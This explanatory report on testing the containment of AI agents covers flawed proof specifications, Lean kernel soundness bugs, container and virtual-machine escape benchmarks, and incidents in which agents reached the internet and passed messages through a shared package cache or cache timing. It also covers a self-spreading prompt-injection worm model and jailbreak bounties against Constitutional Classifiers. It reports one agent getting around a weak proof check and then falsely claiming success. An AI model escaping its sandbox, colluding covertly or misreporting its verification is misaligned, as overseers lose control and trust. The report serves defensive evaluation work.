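*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) examines which parts of CompCert could still cause it to produce wrong code, including its models of the source and target languages and its methods for calling outside algorithms. Users can choose to use only the features that the proof covers. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear control platform that uses CompCert and strictly avoids its unproved extensions.

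### Sixteen faults around three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used code review and testing to find 16 faults in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each prototype keeps copies of data consistent across several servers and has a machine-checked proof.

| Where the fault lay | Number | Example |
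|---|---|---|
| Unproved code between the proved program and the network or disk | 11 | Chapar assumed that the network never loses or repeats a packet, but used a protocol that allows both |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require a repeated request to take effect only once |

None of the 16 faults was in the proved protocols, although the researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol faults, which are numerous in mature unproved systems. The faults were concentrated in a few hundred lines of code where proved and unproved parts meet, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs assume to be correct. The researchers then wrote tests for that code alone, and these could detect 13 of the 16 faults.

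The study focused on source code and specifications and left out the operating system and hardware, so it can't show that those are safer. But the interface is a good place to start testing. In CaMeL, the corresponding interfaces are the code that attaches labels to a tool's results and the code that passes one agent's output to the next, and the 2026 tests found their failures there.

### The assumptions behind seL4

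The seL4 kernel's developers have made testing easier by publishing the assumptions behind their proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of caches and the hardware itself. The proof also assumes that no device other than the processor and its memory manager writes directly to memory, or that any such device behaves properly. A customer who adds a device that writes directly to memory must also verify its driver.

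The page says that, for virtual memory, the machine-checked proof doesn't force the developers to identify every condition they need, so readers have to trust that they did. Another assumption, that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can pass, is known to be false. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, which leaves room for leaks like Spectre.

A proof that depends on a list of assumptions is still valuable, because people only have to check those few assumptions instead of the entire kernel. On some processors, the developers have shortened the list by using a separate tool to check the compiled kernel against the source, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The page advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead, because they are much more likely to cause trouble.

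### AI testers against machine-checked code

In 2026, AI agents made this kind of search much easier. Ten agents had built lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved parts of it correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One of the main theorems guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when Claude attacked it. The tester removed the theorems and documentation first, so that Claude wouldn't see that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 random-testing programs for about 19 hours and made over 105 million attempts.

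Testing found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting program that every Lean program needs and every Lean proof assumes is correct. It also found that a malformed file could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about.

The clean part of the result is impressive, but the theorems are not the only reason for it, because the Lean language itself prevents most memory errors. The quoted theorem also applies to data that lean-zip compressed, while an attacker would supply a file made some other way.

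### Faults in the proof checkers

Random testing finds bugs in the software used for formal proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that such testing led developers to fix fifty bugs in Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C programs. The testing also exposed faults in commercial tools that hardware companies rely on when approving chip designs.

Such a fault is most serious in the kernel of a proof checker, the small core that decides whether each step is valid. Lean (2026) fixed one on 22 July that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A hostile program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had simpler ways to cheat. The fault did not affect the recommended method for checking proofs from an untrusted source.

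Six days later, Lean fixed a more serious bug that let a hostile program get the kernel to accept any theorem, even under the recommended method. An independent checker, nanoda, didn't have the same bug, but Ramana Kumar showed that a proof could exploit this bug and a different one in nanoda at the same time. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the Lean bug was discovered through a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, that Kumar had produced with AI assistance. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed another Lean bug that let a very short bogus proof appear as checked.

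These cases cast little doubt on proofs written in good faith, but they matter when an AI has to prove that its own code is safe, because it may find a way to satisfy the checker without satisfying the specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software that AI agents wrote and verified, reports that one agent got around a weak check and then claimed success. A developer who accepts proofs from the contained AI should treat the checker as part of the containment boundary and run at least two independent checkers, though a determined attacker may defeat both.

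### Proofs of the wrong statement

The software in *The Prover Is the Judge* passed 49,280 proof checks and still had defects. One component for encoding data worked with only one of its settings, and another derived encryption keys with parts in the wrong order. The proofs succeeded because the specification did not rule out these mistakes.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often AI agents could write a program and prove it correct against a flawed specification. Claude did so for 34 of 81 specifications with known flaws, and GPT-5.4 for 33. The risk was much higher when the flaw made the specification too weak, for instance by leaving out a constraint. Claude completed the proof for 13 of the 17 such specifications, and for 21 of the other 64. This makes sense because a specification that demands too little is easier to satisfy, while one that demands something impossible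 blocks the proof. Comparing specifications with their intended meaning exposed more of the flaws than trying to prove programs correct.

*Pre-QED* (2026) avoids hand-written specifications by turning an existing random test for a software library into the statement that the test passes for every possible input. A Claude agent then tries to prove the statement and repairs the library if it finds a real bug. Across 123 libraries, the method found hundreds of bugs, including some that random testing would be unlikely to find because they appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. But each proof covers only the way its test uses the library, so the library can still fail when a program uses it differently.

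A tester could check the email assistant's specification by listing ten events that the company would consider a leak and determining whether the proved statement forbids each one. The list could include the forecast appearing in an invitation, in a file name or as a paraphrase. This takes an afternoon and needs no attack software.

### Certificates for neural networks

A certificate of robustness is a narrow proof about the boundary a classifier has learned. For a particular image, it guarantees that no change smaller than a stated size will alter the classifier's answer.

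In randomised smoothing, a common method, the classifier labels many copies of the image with random noise added and takes the most frequent label. If that label appears with probability of at least p, and p is above one half, no change shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Since p comes from a sample, the certificate also has a small, known chance of being wrong.

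With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A typical image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Raising all of them by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, makes a change nobody would notice, but its length is 1.52, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein used this gap in *Breaking Certified Defenses* (2020). They looked for smooth changes in colour and shading that are large by this measure but hard for a person to see. The altered images got wrong labels, often with certificates as large as those of ordinary images. The mathematics was correct, but a certificate guarantees only that nearby images get the same label, which can be wrong. The mistake was to use distance as a measure of whether images look the same to a person.

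### Can the world be specified well enough?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees for AI systems that act in the world, and argues that testing alone can't give enough assurance for very capable systems in critical settings. The approach needs a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in that model. The model may include uncertainty, and the guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

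Critics doubt that anyone can supply the model of the world that a safety proof needs. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs are about symbols, and that their strong guarantees don't carry over to the physical world because nobody can describe or measure it precisely enough. To prove that a new drug will never harm a patient, for example, someone would need a reliable model of the human body. The seL4 developers, who have more practical experience of proof than most, partly agree, writing that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to validate these by other means.

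Supporters can answer that a model can be useful without being complete. An engineer can prove that a bridge design stays within a load limit without modelling every vehicle, as long as the model never underestimates the load. Supporters can also limit the system to narrow tasks that are easier to describe. The old objection that proofs take too much expert labour is much weaker now that AI agents can write them for more than a hundred libraries.

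Making proofs easier to produce doesn't settle the argument over specifications, and could make it more urgent, as the 34 programs that Claude proved correct against flawed specifications suggest. The critics seem right about broad goals such as "cause no harm", which nobody has specified in a way that others would accept. Their objection is weaker for containment, where the forbidden event can often be a fact about a computer. For example, a developer can specify that no message containing labelled data goes to an outside address, prove it under stated assumptions and test those assumptions. Whether the summary gave the finance director a false impression of the budget is not a fact of this kind, and CaMeL's developers left it out of their guarantee.

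## Testing sandboxes and virtual machines against capable AI agents

Design guarantees such as CaMeL's hold only if the operating system and the isolation underneath the program work. For an agent that writes and runs its own code, that isolation is often the main boundary. Suppose the email assistant is extended to chart the budget by writing a small program and running it in a sandbox. If the program can escape the sandbox, it may be able to reach the mail server directly, bypassing the interpreter's checks on outgoing mail.

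Breaking out of a well-maintained sandbox used to take rare expertise, so most developers could assume that code running inside one wouldn't escape. In 2026, AI agents started finding ways out by themselves.

### What each kind of isolation shares with the host

The host, the machine that runs the sandbox, can't cut the agent off entirely, because the agent needs processor time, memory, storage and usually some way to exchange data. Each of these adds something to attack, because software on the host has to handle requests from inside the sandbox, and a mistake in handling an unusual request may give the agent a way out.

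A container relies on the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, to keep the agent's programs apart from everything else. According to the news site The Stack, Linux does this with namespaces, which hide other programs, files and networks, control groups, which cap processor time and memory, and seccomp, which can block selected system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. But the kernel accepts hundreds of kinds of system call, and a serious flaw in one of them can expose the whole machine. gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, intercepts many of the calls before they reach the host's kernel. An attacker may then need one flaw to take over gVisor and another to get from there into the host.

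A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. But the virtual machine shares the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) with the host, along with the programs that imitate a disk, a network card or a screen. A minimal virtual machine, or microVM, such as Firecracker, leaves out most of the imitated devices but still depends on the hypervisor, the physical processor and any network services its owner connects to it.

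### Containers with planted weaknesses

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, built a benchmark of 18 escape tasks. In each task, an agent could run commands inside a container with a deliberately added weakness of a known type. The researchers told the agent to escape but not which weakness to look for. To succeed, it had to return a secret string from a file on the host. The host was a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped the container was still contained.

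Four tasks involved the system that manages containers across machines, eight the software that runs each container, and six the kernel. Experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need. Each model had five runs per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run.

GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49% and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. The large models did well at levels 1 and 2, where the weaknesses resemble careless settings found in real systems. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40% of the time. No model succeeded at level 4 or 5.

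Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many runs cost about a dollar. Marchand and colleagues warn that this trend averages over very different weaknesses, and that a lack of successes at one budget doesn't rule out an escape.

About two months after models scored zero at levels 4 and 5, the researchers gave newer models 100 million tokens per run, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. The token budget was 40 times larger than before, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a better model from that of a longer search.

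Claude Mythos Preview still failed in 14 runs, all of which involved a sandbox crash. Among the other new models, between 47% and 65% of failures involved a crash. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because in a real deployment a crash would attract attention and end the agent's work. Success rates at large token budgets are therefore a poor measure of skill, since an agent that crashed its sandbox early never used the rest of its tokens. A developer testing a real sandbox should report crashes separately, because an agent that can bring down the host from inside has found a flaw in the boundary, even if it hasn't yet turned the flaw into an escape.

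Low scores can also reflect reluctance. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of runs, far fewer than the older GPT-5, but it stopped working before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures. (All these runs told the agent to escape, whereas O’Rahilly and Kaviani measured how often models reach outside without being told to.)

Every task in the benchmark contains a weakness, so the benchmark measures the attacker's skill, not the security of the containers people use. It doesn't show that any model can escape a carefully configured container with no known flaws. It may be most useful as a ready-made set of planted bypasses for checking whether a tester's agent can find them. The set is fairly easy, because people have already published attacks on all of these weaknesses, and the agent may have learned about them in training.

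The agents also found four escape routes that the researchers had not planted. Two used default login details that the researchers had left in the virtual machine. The researchers made these mistakes while building an environment specifically to study escapes, so developers with less interest in escapes should expect to make them too.

The benchmark leaves out escapes from virtual machines, leaks through hardware, attempts to persuade staff, and undiscovered flaws. Nobody monitored the containers for intruders, and the agents had no need to be stealthy, so a defended production system could be considerably harder to escape. But the agents were simple, without web search or long-term memory, and better-equipped agents might do better. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat ordinary containers as insufficient by default. They cite similar advice from Britain's National Cyber Security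 Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

### Three rounds against one virtual machine

In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits tested whether that minimum is enough. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes how a tester had GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, try to break out of the kind of virtual machine the tester would normally use as a sandbox. To succeed, the agent had to read a file on the host. After each of the first two rounds, the tester updated the software and let the agent try again.

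| Round | State of the software | Flaws the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As the tester had it | One in the host's kernel, made public a few weeks earlier | The host crashed after about an hour |
| 2 | Kernel updated to the latest version from the Linux distribution | One publicly known, and one that developers had fixed without marking it as a security problem | Escape |
| 3 | Device and network software also rebuilt from the newest source code, with few features | Three previously unknown, and one fixed at the source but not yet in the distribution | Escape |

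Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but the first attack only crashed the host. The tester was sure the agent would have got it working with more revision, which is plausible given what followed. The agent worked for about 12 hours at a stretch, dropped approaches that failed and needed little help from the tester, who mainly restarted the host when it froze.

The updates between rounds make this a much better test than three attempts on the same machine. After round 1, a defender could have said that the owner should install updates. Round 2 showed that installing the distribution's updates isn't enough if fixes are slow to reach it. By round 3, most of the flaws had no fix available yet.

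Although it involved only one tester and one machine, the test disproved the general claim that a standard virtual machine with current software will contain any AI agent. But it provides little evidence of how often virtual machines fail. The three rounds used the same agent on the same computer, so they weren't independent trials. The computer ran an older Linux release with its protections against processor flaws switched off, although the agent's attempt to exploit this was too unreliable to use. The agent also started outside the virtual machine so that it could keep working after a crash. Nobody was trying to detect it, and a company with good monitoring might have stopped it.

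Some of the agent's attempts failed. It found a flaw in the code that draws the screen but couldn't use it because the virtual machine was running without a display. It also found a weakness in the host's printing service, but a Linux security feature that limits which files a program can open kept the agent from reaching the target file. Removing shared parts and adding a second barrier each blocked a route, though the agent then found others.

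The tester also ran the agent against Firecracker. The agent froze the host using kernel flaws that already had fixes, but it didn't escape. The tester thinks it might have with more time, and calls Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target". The failure is some evidence of containment because the same agent had just broken out of a standard virtual machine, so it was clearly capable and willing. But one failed run barely limits how high the agent's success rate could be.

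### OpenAI's attack on its own training environment

Attackers with a far larger budget did escape minimal virtual machines a few weeks later, in tests that OpenAI ran after a series of incidents.

In one incident that summer, the testing company Irregular mistakenly connected a supposedly isolated environment to the internet, and a model broke into a real website with the same address as its fictional target (OpenAI, 2026). In the Hugging Face incident, agents got online without such a mistake, by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages and that the sandboxes were allowed to reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents also used the service as a message board to share the methods they had found.

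Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and test them by attacking them itself. On 20 September, a research model still reached the internet through a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses. Either the earlier tests had missed the error or somebody had introduced it since. OpenAI paused training again. Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* describes the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack as insufficient.

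During the second pause, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the environment. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) puts the effort at hundreds of billions of tokens. Even 200 billion would pay for 2,000 of the longest runs in the container benchmark. OpenAI told teams of agents to reach the live internet, cross internal security boundaries and communicate between isolated environments, and it gave some of them source code and technical documentation. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, groups the weaknesses they found into three classes:

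- Escapes from virtual machines. Agents combined software flaws to get out of lightweight virtual machines and run code on the hosts.
- Paths to the internet. Agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that gave the training environment limited internet connectivity.
- Communication between isolated tasks. Agents exchanged test secrets by measuring how quickly a shared processor fetched data from its cache, a small, fast memory. Other channels used shared storage or competition for processor time. Most of these channels were slow and hard to use.

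The escapes weaken general trust in minimal virtual machines, which The Stack reports OpenAI chose for isolation. They don't show that Firecracker itself failed. DIGIT gives Kata Containers, gVisor and Moby/Docker as examples of the open-source projects that OpenAI helped to fix. But agents with a large budget and the source code are a much more demanding test than one agent on one tester's computer.

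OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. By then, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it had fixed the flaws that the agents found and barred internet access. DIGIT also reports tighter network restrictions and more monitoring. Cutting off the internet was probably the most valuable change, because an offline environment no longer needs most of the services that offered a limited connection. The agents had found holes in nearly all of those services, which suggests that fixing them one at a time would have left other holes.

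One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had fixed the mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. Trail of Bits' agent had relied on the same kind of delay in its second round. An agent that can read source code can look for fixes that users haven't received yet.

OpenAI's account is more useful than a report that nothing got out, because it includes what the attackers were told to do, roughly how much they spent and where they succeeded. But a list of repaired flaws doesn't show how many are left. To estimate that, a reader would want to know how long the agents then searched the repaired environment without finding another way out. Outside checks also matter. BNN Bloomberg reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities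 in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told both organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

### Testing the whole environment

In these incidents, the agents first got out through a package service, a faulty address lookup and an internet connection that shouldn't have existed, rather than through a flaw in the virtual machine. A severe test of the virtual machine alone could have accurately recorded no escapes, but the result would have been of little use because the test wouldn't have covered these routes.

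The test should therefore cover the whole environment in which the agent will run. For the email assistant's charting feature, that includes the service that supplies software packages, the address lookup, the login system, the log collector and any passwords the agent could reach. If testers leave the package service out of the test copy to save effort, they will miss one of the most likely escape routes. The result applies to the environment as configured on the day of the test, so a change to any of these parts is a reason to test again.

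The environment also includes the other agents in it. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. Among 20,000 agents working separately, there is an 86% chance that at least one gets out, but on average only two do. If the first one can leave instructions where the others will read them, all 20,000 may follow. This is roughly what happened on the Artifactory message board, and a test with one agent in one sandbox can't detect it. The relevant amount of search is the total across all the agents, because they can share what they learn.

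The test should also cover the people and programs that respond to an alarm. DIGIT reports that in the September incident, monitoring detected the activity within 15 minutes, but the training run didn't stop until about two and a half hours after the first unauthorised connection. The response to the Hugging Face incident was much slower. One of OpenAI's teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who later handled the incident didn't know what it meant. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the package service. Staff rebuilt it and restarted the evaluations, and by 8 July agents were back online.

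That crash is a reason for caution about the container benchmark's scoring rule. It attracted attention, as Marchand and colleagues would expect, but the attack continued because the people who responded didn't yet understand the crash's cause. A developer can test the response directly by having a harmless program make a forbidden connection, without telling staff in advance, and timing how long the run takes to stop.

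AISI changed more than its sandboxes after agents in its own hacking exercise acted against real people and systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, monitoring while evaluations run, and a review of how AISI designs evaluations. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it finished the first phase of this work. A stronger sandbox wouldn't have prevented the incident, since the agents already had internet access and AISI hadn't told them exactly how they could use it.

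### Whether sandboxing is enough

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) discusses a danger that remains even if no agent escapes its sandbox. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes the post as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. That provides "the two halves of a worm", a program that spreads by copying itself. One half is a message that takes over an agent, and the other is an agent that carries the message to the next one. Personal assistants could pass such messages through email or shared documents in the same way.

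There is some evidence for both halves. OpenAI found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. Green also cites OpenAI's alignment researchers, who found that models will spread self-copying prompt injections, but adds that nobody has seen one outside a test.

Defenders of sandboxing can reply that the package cache was a flaw in the sandbox, and that agents can't leave each other messages if no sandbox can write to anything that another one reads. This is a good answer for a training environment, and OpenAI's offline design partly achieves that separation. Worms couldn't get around it through the cache-timing channel, because the channel can't take over an agent that isn't already measuring and decoding the signal. Even at one bit per second, a 200-character instruction would also take about 27 minutes to send. The channel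 could still help agents that have agreed to cooperate.

The reply works much less well for deployed assistants, because they exchange messages as part of their job. Suppose a hostile email takes over one employee's assistant, which sends copies to 100 colleagues, and each colleague's assistant has a 2% chance of obeying it. Each takeover then leads to two more on average, so the email keeps spreading until somebody notices or it runs out of new mailboxes. With 40 colleagues the average is 0.8, and the outbreak usually dies out. Giving each assistant a separate virtual machine wouldn't help, and neither would a rule that allows mail only to company addresses, because every copy stays inside the company.

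A 2% success rate could therefore be tolerable for an assistant with few contacts but dangerous for one that can write to the whole company. Testing one assistant at a time can measure that rate, but it can't show whether the message still works after being passed on, since an assistant may shorten or reword it. To test that, a developer could connect a few hundred test assistants, plant a harmless message in one mailbox with an instruction to forward it, and count how many assistants pass it on.

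## Deciding when to stop searching and when a result expires

A search for bypasses has no natural end. Trail of Bits stopped after three rounds against its virtual machine, but a fourth might have found something else. The result starts to go out of date once testers stop, because the software changes and attackers improve.

### Estimating what more search would find

Software testers have to decide when to stop a fuzzer, a program that feeds millions of generated inputs to other software and watches for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecology. Ecologists who trap insects in a rainforest never catch every species, but they can estimate what they missed from the rare species they caught. If many species turned up exactly once, many others were probably missed. *STADS* treats each input as a trapped insect and each behaviour of the program as a species.

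The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is

U = f₁ / n,

where n is the number of inputs tried and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. If 100,000 inputs have produced four behaviours that appeared only once, U is 4/100,000, or 0.004%. The tester should expect to need about 25,000 more inputs to see something new. To see why this works, imagine shuffling the inputs. The last one shows something new only if no other input shares its behaviour, and that is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

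Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files, and counted each path through the code as a behaviour. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once, so U, the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path, was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, U was about 8 in ten million, and the expected wait for a new path had grown from a minute and a half to 15 minutes. The fuzzer's display would have misled a tester because it shows the time since the last new path, which was 18 minutes at 12 hours but 31 seconds at 24 hours.

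A related formula estimates the number of undiscovered behaviours as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. After 24 hours, the fuzzer had seen 95 paths once and 42 twice, which gives an estimate of 107 undiscovered paths and a total of about 5,200. By the end of the week it had found 5,392, so the estimate was somewhat low.

Testers can turn such estimates into a stopping rule. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of stopping when a fuzzer finds fewer than 10 new branches of the code in 15 minutes. It's best to set the threshold before the search starts, because a tester who hopes for a clean result could otherwise choose a stopping point that favors one.

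### New behaviour is not the same as a bypass

Most new behaviours are harmless. The week on libjpeg-turbo, for example, produced thousands of paths and no crashes. Lee and Böhme, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, therefore distinguish residual risk, the chance that the next input exposes a new bug, from the chance that it shows any new behaviour. If no bypass has occurred yet, the first will count as a new behaviour, so U estimates an upper limit on the chance that the next input is a bypass.

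That limit is often loose. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs without a crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.4 in 100 million, roughly 30 times lower than U. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore more useful for deciding whether a search is still productive than for bounding the risk. Both calculations assume that the inputs are independent draws from the same source.

With an AI system, the tester also has to decide what counts as a behaviour. Suppose the email assistant's testers record only whether the forecast leaked. After two attempts without a leak, they have seen one behaviour twice, and U is zero. If they instead count every differently worded reply as a new behaviour, nearly every behaviour occurs only once, and U stays close to 100%. A definition between these two would be more useful, such as the sequence of tools the assistant called and whether any call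 broke a rule.

Fuzzers learn during a search by keeping the inputs that reached new code and building on them, much as an attacker builds on a promising email. The chance of finding a specific error therefore increases during the search, so an estimate of residual risk based on the whole history can be too low. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* and developed estimators that allow for it.

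The effect can be large. A related forecast, made ten minutes into fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, was that the fuzzer would have reached 71.7% of program statements five minutes later, but it reached 83.3%. In the example with 100,000 inputs, suppose all four of the behaviours seen once came from the last 10,000 inputs, after the attacker had changed method. The chance of something new is then closer to 4 in 10,000, ten times the original estimate. Böhme's 2018 tests found that the estimates became more accurate as the campaigns went on, despite the bias. But the estimates apply only to inputs that the particular fuzzer can generate. A low U means that one way of searching is unlikely to find much more, but a tester with a new idea may still find something in an hour.

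### The cost of the next discovery

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how discoveries depend on computing power, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines found the same known vulnerabilities in half the time. But each additional vulnerability took a multiple of the computing needed for the one before. If each new vulnerability requires doubling the machines, three more require eight times as many machines, and ten more about 1,000 times as many.

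Böhme and Falk didn't run these larger fleets. They rescaled the timing of their existing runs and assumed the machines would coordinate perfectly, so real costs would be higher.

In their hypothetical example, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. By their rule, an attacker with twice Google's 2.5 million machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug in a month. An attacker with 100 times Google's number would find at most five.

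A developer who has searched hard and fixed everything is therefore at little risk from an attacker who spends slightly more on the same method. An attacker who spends 100 times as much will probably find something, and for containment one bypass may be enough. The rule also gives no assurance about a different method, whose early discoveries may still be cheap. Trail of Bits' agent found three unknown flaws in a single round, using far fewer than a million machines. A developer whose search has slowed down should usually spend any additional money on a different kind of attacker.

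If testers found a flaw easily and nobody fixed it, a developer can't count on it staying hidden, because an attacker with ten times the computing power finds it in a tenth of the time.

### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has repeatedly tested a family of filters called Constitutional Classifiers and published both successes and failures. These filters are models that read a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that another model writes from a list of rules, the "constitution". Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions.

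In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe inviting 405 people to test a prototype and offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An estimated 183 people took an active part. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical as a product.

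One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak because of a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it, because the classifiers had worked. Excluding it is fair for a claim about the classifiers, but a claim about the whole boundary would have to include it.

By February 2025, Anthropic had an updated safeguard that raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points compared with an unguarded model. It then invited the public to attack a guarded model, apparently one using this safeguard. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the outcome.

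| | Prototype test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 who passed at least one question |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Results after submission, usually with one retry | Automatic grading during the challenge |
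| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days of the challenge, but four participants did in the last two. If Anthropic had closed the challenge after day five, it would have had a second clean result.

The updated filter refused less than the prototype, but these results don't show that this made it weaker. If people found universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours on both systems, a 4,720-hour test would still have a 28% chance of finding none. The challenge also had different questions and faster feedback, which Anthropic says made jailbreaks easier to find. The prototype could have passed its test even if a few thousand more hours of testing would have broken it.

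In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report further tests of the older design and its successors. The older design judged answers without seeing the questions, which let attackers disguise an answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The new classifiers read both together. In the table, a serious bypass is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

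| System | Queries | Serious bypasses | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Single classifier for questions and answers | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |

The single classifier's rate is less than half the older design's, but two bypasses are very little evidence. If the two systems were equally strong and each query had the same chance of success, a result at least this favourable to the single classifier would still occur about 25% of the time.

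The zero in the last row no longer holds, because experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The final version adds probes, which are small classifiers that use the guarded model's internal activity. This version flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and more than 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues found fewer serious bypasses per query in it than in any of their other systems. But at the rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, attackers would find none in 1,700 hours 63% of the time. The result is good evidence that a universal jailbreak isn't easy to find, but much weaker evidence that an expert team with automated tools couldn't find one.

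Cunningham and colleagues also report how long successful attackers worked. The four universal jailbreaks of the older design took an average of 27 hours each, according to the testers. The one against the single classifier took 100 hours, and serious bypasses of the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours.

Expert time is easier to understand than a rate per million queries, and an increase is encouraging. But these averages leave out testers who gave up, and the 100-hour figure comes from a single success. If testers stop after 50 hours each, nobody can record a bypass that takes 100. Better tools may also reduce the hours needed even if the filter hasn't changed.

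### Why results age

Even a thorough search tests containment only against the attackers available at the time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A sandbox that held against earlier models in August hadn't been tested against an attacker with that ability.

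Published flaws age a result faster, because publication turns an expensive discovery into a cheap repetition, as in Trail of Bits' first round.

The boundary also changes when a developer updates the model, loosens a filter that annoys customers or connects a new tool. A routine update can introduce an error like the one that sent extra tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, and a test of the filter alone would miss it.

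A full search after every small update would be too expensive, so it makes sense to match the retest to the event.

| Event | Retest |
|---|---|
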